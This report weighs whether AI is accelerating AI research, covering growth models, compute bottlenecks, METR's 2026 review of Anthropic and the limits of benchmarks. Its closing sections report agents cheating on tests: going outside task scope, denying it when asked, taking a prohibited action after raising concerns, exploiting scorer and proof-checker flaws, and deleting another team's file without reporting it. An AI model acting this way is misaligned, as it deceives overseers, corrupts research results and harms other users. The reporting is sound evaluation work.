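The basic model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord makes a similar criticism. Because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which could happen without the AI becoming any more intelligent.

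Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, while if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Lasting acceleration needs both to improve quickly enough, so each has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether the acceleration lasts.

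Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. On test tasks from the evaluator METR, the horizon had recently doubled about every 131 days. Comparing this trend with how work is distributed across task lengths suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work AI could not yet do. If people still had to do half of the research, the next doubling would reduce their share to 20%, and the one after that to 8%.

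After subtracting the progress that came from more training compute, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The returns for efficiency are 1.07, as in the table above. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

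Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and some inputs come from different years. The capability result also assumes that a research task's length determines how hard it is for AI. That is doubtful, because agents that can program for many hours still misjudge whether a small experiment has shown anything. If AI still can't do a few short tasks, extending the time horizon won't automate them.

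### Thinkers and experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. A loop that multiplies the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips could end up with millions of them waiting to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula

R = [½ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

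R is useful research effort, E is compute for experiments and L is the number of thinkers, whether human or AI. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinkers and experiments can replace each other. When σ is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

R = 2 / (1/E + 1/L)

With E fixed at 1, ten times as many thinkers raise R to 1.82 and a hundred times as many raise it to 1.98. Even an unlimited number can only double it. The table shows results for other values of σ.

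| σ | 10 times the thinkers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows what this means for the growth model. If σ is above 1, compute is not a lasting bottleneck, and r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and both inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

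They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. The companies did, and the estimate was 2.58.

But companies may have needed more compute per researcher because their models were growing. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinkers contribute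 nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and the researchers had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, that amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, far more than the one-third assumption implies. The first result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the result fell to 0.89, slightly below 1.

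People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better thinkers need fewer experiments, because they design them more carefully, abandon bad ideas earlier and learn from small tests. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. A one-time improvement in prediction would not remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments would still stop growing. But if AI kept getting better at prediction, the effective number of experiments would keep growing. The transformer's history is a reason not to rely too much on small experiments, since they revealed less than a tenth of its apparent advantage at large scale.

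Research can also accelerate a lot before a bottleneck limits it. With a σ of 0.8, research effort could grow 16-fold. If λ were 1, one year at that level would produce as much progress as 16 years at the original level. Compute seems more likely to limit the size of an acceleration than to prevent one from starting, unless σ is close to zero.

### How much research a better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop in terms of ability instead of efficiency. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these three links shows whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one on the next pass through the loop.

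They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, so one more point requires algorithms to be roughly 15% more efficient. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both recently grown about threefold a year. One point therefore takes about 15% more research, and the loop sustains itself only if each extra point of ability makes research at least 15% more productive.

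A rough calculation suggests that the gain has been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI's effect on engineers was uncertain at the time of the earlier model, but Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably lower, though they expect it to rise as AI takes on more of the work.

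The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 1.89, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the loop would need a gain of only about 8% per point to sustain itself, so 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for ruling out a self-sustaining loop. The biggest gaps are in the laboratories' records, especially how much they spend on experiments and on running AI researchers.

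Even a self-sustaining loop might accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere. AI could keep getting better at speeding up training code, which can be tested quickly, without getting much better at medicine or management. Such a system would not be a superintelligence if the definition covers virtually all tasks. It might still discover a more general way of learning that then improved its other abilities.

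### Loops through chips and the wider economy

The discussion so far has assumed that compute is fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI improving several kinds of technology at once. Better software helps to design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. AI also makes the economy more productive, which pays for more research and more chips. Explosive growth is then possible even if no single feedback loop could sustain itself.

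A simplified version with two technologies shows why. Suppose that AI does all software research, and that increasing AI labour by 1% increases chip research by f%. AI labour depends on software multiplied by chips, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If AI labour grows at a rate G, steady growth in software is r_software · G and steady growth in chips is f · r_chips · G. Their sum exceeds G, and growth accelerates, if

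r_software + f · r_chips > 1

With the estimate of 0.83 for software from chess, a software-only loop would fade. But if r is 5 for chips and AI contributes only 5% of chip research (f = 0.05), the sum is 0.83 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.08, and growth accelerates. These numbers are only illustrative, and chip density may overstate how much computing a company can buy. But they show how a small contribution to a field with high returns can turn a fading loop into an accelerating one. The wider economy adds a third term. If 1% more AI labour led to 0.1% more spending on chips, the sum would rise by another 0.1.

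The general model can include any number of technologies and uses a table of each one's effect on every other. The table's largest eigenvalue (a number that summarises how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement) determines whether growth accelerates. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

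That result is striking because it needs so little automation outside software, but it assumes full automation of software research, which is very demanding. In August 2026 Claude still did none of Anthropic's measured research work with full autonomy. The loops through chips and the economy also include factories and power plants, and a smooth growth model can easily understate their delays. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough, so the speed of automation is one of the main points of disagreement.

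### Weak links

Charles Jones, who devised the original growth model, is more sceptical about the speed of automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe production as a chain of essential tasks. The formula resembles the one for thinkers and experiments, with σ below 1, but has many tasks instead of two inputs. Even if every task but one produced an infinite amount, total output would be finite, because the remaining task would be the weak link.

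Their historical evidence supports this picture. In the tasks they studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. But most productivity growth came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If companies had automated no more tasks after 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving this quickly.

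Jones and Tonetti then simulate future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

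These dates depend on which tasks companies had automated and when, which is difficult to measure. The economists got this information by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". History may also be a poor guide to a technology that can learn many different tasks at once. Unlike a steam engine, which could not take over bookkeeping, one AI model can write programs, check contracts and answer customers.

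The two papers also disagree less than the gap between six years and several decades suggests. Jones and Tonetti mainly study the whole economy, including building houses and caring for the sick. AI research is a much smaller set of tasks, most of which people do on computers, and companies could automate nearly all of it while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Genewein and colleagues likewise consider an explosive transition to superintelligence most plausible if AI can improve a wide range of its own abilities with full autonomy.

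Weak links could still slow AI research itself. In Tadepalli's model, with a σ of 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research could grow only fourfold if people had to do half the tasks. The limit would rise to 100-fold if they did a tenth of the tasks and 10,000-fold if they did a hundredth, partly because people could concentrate on the tasks that remained. The last few per cent of automation may therefore matter more than everything before it, which makes current automation rates a poor guide to what would happen near the end.

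### Can an acceleration last?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against sustained acceleration in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Showing that AI can improve AI for a few rounds is much easier than showing that growth will keep speeding up until AI is far beyond human level. Thorstad thinks the claim of continued acceleration is unusual enough to need very strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it. His specific objections are mostly that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually apply.

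Estimates of r do not refute the first of these objections, but they show that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if returns are high enough. The objection about slow steps is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training requires two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by only half. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Similarly, an algorithm that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

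Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows slowly even when the things that produce it grow quickly. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace while their computing power has grown exponentially. But whether this progress looks slow depends on the scale, because steady growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The relevant scale for a self-improvement loop is how much useful research a system can do, and rating points are a poor measure of that.

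The demand for evidence is reasonable when the claim is that growth will accelerate through many orders of magnitude, but a transition to superintelligence may need much less growth. By the rough calculation for large groups of agents, a company that starts with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would need 8 to 37 times as many to outperform 30,000 human experts while working ten times as fast. Even the fading loop in the right column of the growth table improves software 55-fold in five years. For problems that divide well among many agents, a loop could therefore lead to superintelligence even while slowing down.

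## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI is already helping to build better AI, progress should be faster than before, and AI should explain at least part of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check either, because the leading companies keep most of the relevant data secret. The most thorough attempt so far is an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

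### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

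METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

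The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at the Mythos generation of early 2026, with no change in the underlying rate. The internal models make that much less plausible. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. If that is what happened, part of the apparent doubling was a one-time jump.

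METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Some researchers told METR they had seen early signs that this might soon change.

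Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

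Anthropic's estimates have moved towards METR's. In April 2026 the company described the acceleration as "well short of" a lasting doubling. In its public risk report in August, it called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

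### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude contributes. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

Claude "led" 26% of research and development in August 2026, a figure that is based mostly on Claude's own ratings and covers more than coding. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude took over first, which seems unlikely.

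Claude has improved greatly at some individual tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another Claude judged the results. These results measure how well Claude does assigned work, and are much weaker evidence about whether it was the right work to do.

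Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off if it had no AI but its employees did everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

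People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved hugely since, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust self-reports. In a wider survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

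In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents were closer to the intern than to the researcher in the company's later data, since they still often needed help and rarely did high-level planning. Such an intern can save a lot of time, but its value depends on someone else having good ideas for it to test.

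### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code and the other five on work such as reading, choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 0.625 days and the whole project takes 5.625, so the researcher finishes projects 1.78 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would finish projects only twice as fast.

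This is too pessimistic if researchers can change how they work. When code becomes cheap, they can test ideas that previously required too much programming. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic formula to allow for this:

U = M^β

U is the gain in a researcher's output, M is the increase in the amount of code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

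The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Kwa shows that the answer changes surprisingly little under other assumptions, as long as code output really did rise eightfold. In the table, a low elasticity of substitution means extra code helps little without more of the other work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
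|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will write eight times as much of it only when coding has become extremely fast, which also leaves them far more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, a modest speed-up in coding is enough for them to spend nearly all their time on it. These two effects almost cancel when code output has risen about eightfold. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, as in the ten-day project, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code as before.

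That reasoning depends on researchers writing extra code only when it is worth their time. Some of the extra code may be barely useful, such as a web page for results that nobody would otherwise have bothered to display. People may also write code because it has become fun. And AI may use more lines to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, which is Kwa's very uncertain estimate from the 2025 experiment, useful code has risen only about 4.4-fold. The researcher's gain is then about 1.8 to 2.1, after also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the gain would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though some of Kwa's colleagues think the post puts too much weight on one measure.

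Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that the speed of software research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, a 2.83-fold gain in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes a 3.5-fold gain. Models also improve with more training compute, and writing code faster doesn't make that compute grow faster. The last row of the next table assumes that two-thirds of past progress came from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs.

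| Effect of coding eight times as fast | Fixed mix of work | Flexible mix of work |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's output | 1.78× | 2.83× |
| Speed of software research | 1.37× | 1.77× |
| Overall progress in AI | 1.25× | 1.5× |

The measures that seem furthest apart are therefore fairly compatible. Eight times as much code could speed up AI research overall by a factor of 1.25 to 1.5. METR's figure of about two would require AI to help with more than code, or something else to have sped up as well.

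### Time horizons and pretraining loss

Two other data series cover more than one company. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, reaching around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

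A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, one with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The horizon also covers tasks whose success is easy to check, which are the easiest to train on. METR also tested some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

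Time horizons measure what AI can do, which is an input to AI research, while pretraining loss measures one of the outputs. OpenAI has recorded the loss of 13 models on the same collection of code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to this record and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws would normally predict that the decline slows.

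The record does not include the effects of reinforcement learning or show what caused the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) explains it without any help from AI. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all those improvements and use the compute it had accumulated. The loss would then fall quickly for a while before slowing to a more normal rate. This explanation fits the timing of the break well. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, which also suggests that AI was not the main cause of the break in early 2026.

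### A one-off gain or a loop

AI can speed up research without causing an explosion. Suppose a laboratory doubles its rate of progress by adopting coding agents, but later models don't increase the rate further because people still make all the important decisions. Progress would then continue at the doubled rate. In a self-reinforcing loop, the extra progress would cause another increase in the rate, and then another. METR's estimate of a doubling is compatible with both a one-time increase and a self-reinforcing loop. Even if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, that would not show that the acceleration will continue.

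nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion page begun in 2024, gives a reason to suspect a one-off gain. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change then, but did so in late 2025. Each company seems to have had one doubling, after which its scores rose in roughly a straight line. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling across the industry, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

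This is probably the best alternative to METR's explanation. METR had access to Anthropic's reinforcement learning data and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but it can't publish its reasons. It also thinks other factors helped start the acceleration, so both explanations could be partly right. A new training method could have caused the initial jump, and AI assistance could then have kept progress at the faster rate as the easy gains ran out.

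Compute for experiments is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use a separate and often larger share of compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of research takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays on its old path. If labour and compute both double relative to that path, research speed also doubles, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's share below 50%.

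Whether to credit AI with acceleration that comes from added chips is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But separating the effect of chips from the effect of AI matters for forecasting, because a company can't add chips as quickly as it can improve software. Kwa estimates that tripling compute every year, as Anthropic does, increases effective research input about 1.6-fold a year with no further help from AI. Acceleration that depends on growing compute would weaken if spending stopped growing.

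### Superintelligence within a year?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate of a doubling to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half, and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the doubling itself.

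Finding better algorithms depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the higher rate. Cotra therefore suggests that AI now makes them about ten times as fast, which roughly agrees with informal reports from Anthropic staff of about twelvefold. This would be as if ten days passed inside Anthropic for each day outside, which is very different from giving each researcher nine assistants.

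The tenfold estimate is fragile because the calculation magnifies errors. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's analysis of all developers, and algorithms used to contribute half of it, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast as before. Squaring 1.8 gives a labour gain of just over threefold. Staff reports that agree with the tenfold estimate also support it less than they seem to, because people have judged such gains badly before.

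Cotra then points out that more capable AI should speed up researchers further, and that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the doubling is real and that AI caused most of it. It also assumes that new models keep speeding up research, that no shortage of compute or human judgement slows it down, and that superintelligence doesn't require too much more progress.

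A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the compounding. Progress starts at twice the old rate, and the rate doubles again each time AI advances by as much as it used to in D years. The time needed for N years' worth of old progress is

t = D / (2 ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−N/D))

The table sets N at ten. That number is arbitrary, since nobody knows how much progress would be enough for superintelligence.

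| Old years of progress needed to double the rate again | Time to make ten old years of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months |
| 2 | 1.4 years |
| 4 | 2.4 years |
| 8 | 3.3 years |
| The rate never rises again | 5 years |

The second row is roughly what the Anthropic data would imply if AI had caused the whole acceleration, since the company's rate of progress doubled while it made what would have been two years of progress at the old rate. Finishing within a year requires stronger compounding than that, or less progress to make. If the starting rate were 1.4 instead of 2, the second row would take two years. If research got harder and the rate fell from 2 to 1 over the ten years' worth of progress, finishing would take more than seven years.

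The extrapolation is a useful warning that very rapid change is possible. Even without compounding, ten years of progress would take five. But it is a weak forecast, because one measured doubling can't show how strongly later gains will compound.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to advance extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

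Suppose a loop with a strength of 1 turns every gain into another gain of the same size. A loop five times too weak has a strength of 0.2, so an initial gain of 10% leads to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. With a loop ten times too weak, the total would be only about 11%. AI would be helping to improve AI, but most of the progress would still have to come from outside the loop, through more chips and researchers.

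Naam argues that benchmarks make AI look better at research than it is, because real research problems are messier and harder to check, and that large gains in output, such as an eightfold increase in code, lead to much smaller gains in actual progress. Naam also points out that laboratories have needed exponentially more resources to keep progress steady, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. A laboratory could automate more of its work each year, and its researchers could truthfully report that they were getting much faster, while its models improved no faster than before.

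This last point is strong, and Cotra's own reasoning supports it. If researchers need more and more help from AI to maintain a doubled rate of progress, large gains in their speed are not by themselves evidence of an explosion.

Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but evidence since then has weakened part of his case. METR's November assessment, which included unreleased models he could not have known about, found a clear acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's loss record also shows a striking change of speed. It is no longer reasonable to say that AI progress has merely continued on its earlier trend. But neither result shows the rate of progress continuing to climb, and the change in OpenAI's loss has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve a feedback loop.

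The newer figures also give a rough check of Naam's claim about the loop's strength. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in March and about a twelvefold gain in early November, a threefold increase in eight months. According to dprkay, METR's trend for Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, so the index rose about 19 points in that time. Labour therefore became roughly 6% more productive for each point, and research as a whole about 3% more productive by Greenblatt's formula.

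Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop needs a gain of about 15% per point, or about 8% if the returns to research are as high as some estimates suggest. The loop would therefore need to be 2.5 to 5 times stronger. This is less pessimistic than Naam's estimate, but it also implies that the loop is not self-sustaining. The calculation relies on two informal self-reports, which may not be answers to the same question, and it mixes two slightly different indices, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The loop could also get stronger as AI takes over the decisions that people still make.

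Better data could settle much of this fairly soon. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at about 30 points a year, double its old rate, it will gain about 15 points in six months. With compounding as strong as in the second row of the table, it would gain about 18 points in six months and 51 in a year. Measurement error could hide the gap of about 3 points at six months, but by the end of the year the gap would be about 21 points. To tell whether AI was the cause, outsiders would also need to know how much compute Anthropic had used for experiments.

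## Limits that bear on every route

More chips, new designs, larger groups of agents and self-improving loops lead to better AI only if developers can tell what counts as better. All four depend on physical work that takes time, and on companies and governments letting development continue. Ending the shortages of data and money that threaten scaling would not remove these limits.

### Telling better from worse

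Developers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. They learn little from a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right. If two models score 98% and 99% on a test of 500 questions, the gap is only five questions, which could easily be luck. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 2% of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98% and ranks below one that has also memorised the mistakes.

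Genewein and colleagues report that benchmarks, including some designed to be hard for experts, are saturating faster and faster. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that this widely used set of software problems had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Agents can also look up answers during a test. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination" and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example.

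Harder test questions help only while someone can write and grade them. Beyond that point, examiners might not know whether a strange answer from a superhuman system is a discovery or a mistake.

When a system is trained against a flawed test, the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find the flaw. A way to fool the scorer that turns up in only one attempt in 10,000 is almost certain to turn up in 50,000 attempts. If it gets a higher score than doing the task properly, training will then reinforce it.

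Mathematical proofs and games largely avoid both problems. A program can check a proof one step at a time, however clever the proof is, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. In a game, a system can always play against an equally strong opponent, so the test gets harder as the system improves. But even these checks depend on the software that runs them. The cheating that spread among AI agents in the simulated conference began with a bug in the proof checker that let an agent replace a hard problem with a trivial one.

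Most work has no such check. A company may not learn for years whether its strategy was right, and even then it can't see what would have happened with a different one.

### How often agents cheat

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside a task's permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Another model searched the records for violations and may have missed some, so the true rates of cheating could be higher. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

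The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more models and more ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

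The table gives some of the cheating rates, including several from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column illustrates how such rates could affect automated research, assuming that agents run 1,000 experiments, find 20 real improvements and also report a false improvement every time they cheat.

| Model | Runs with cheating | False share of reported improvements |
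|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 29% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 90% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% |

Even a low rate of cheating matters when real improvements are rare. The last column is a worst case, because independently repeating the successful experiments would expose many of the false results. The low rates at the top suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But a test can count only the cheating it detects, and AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

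### Tests without a human ceiling

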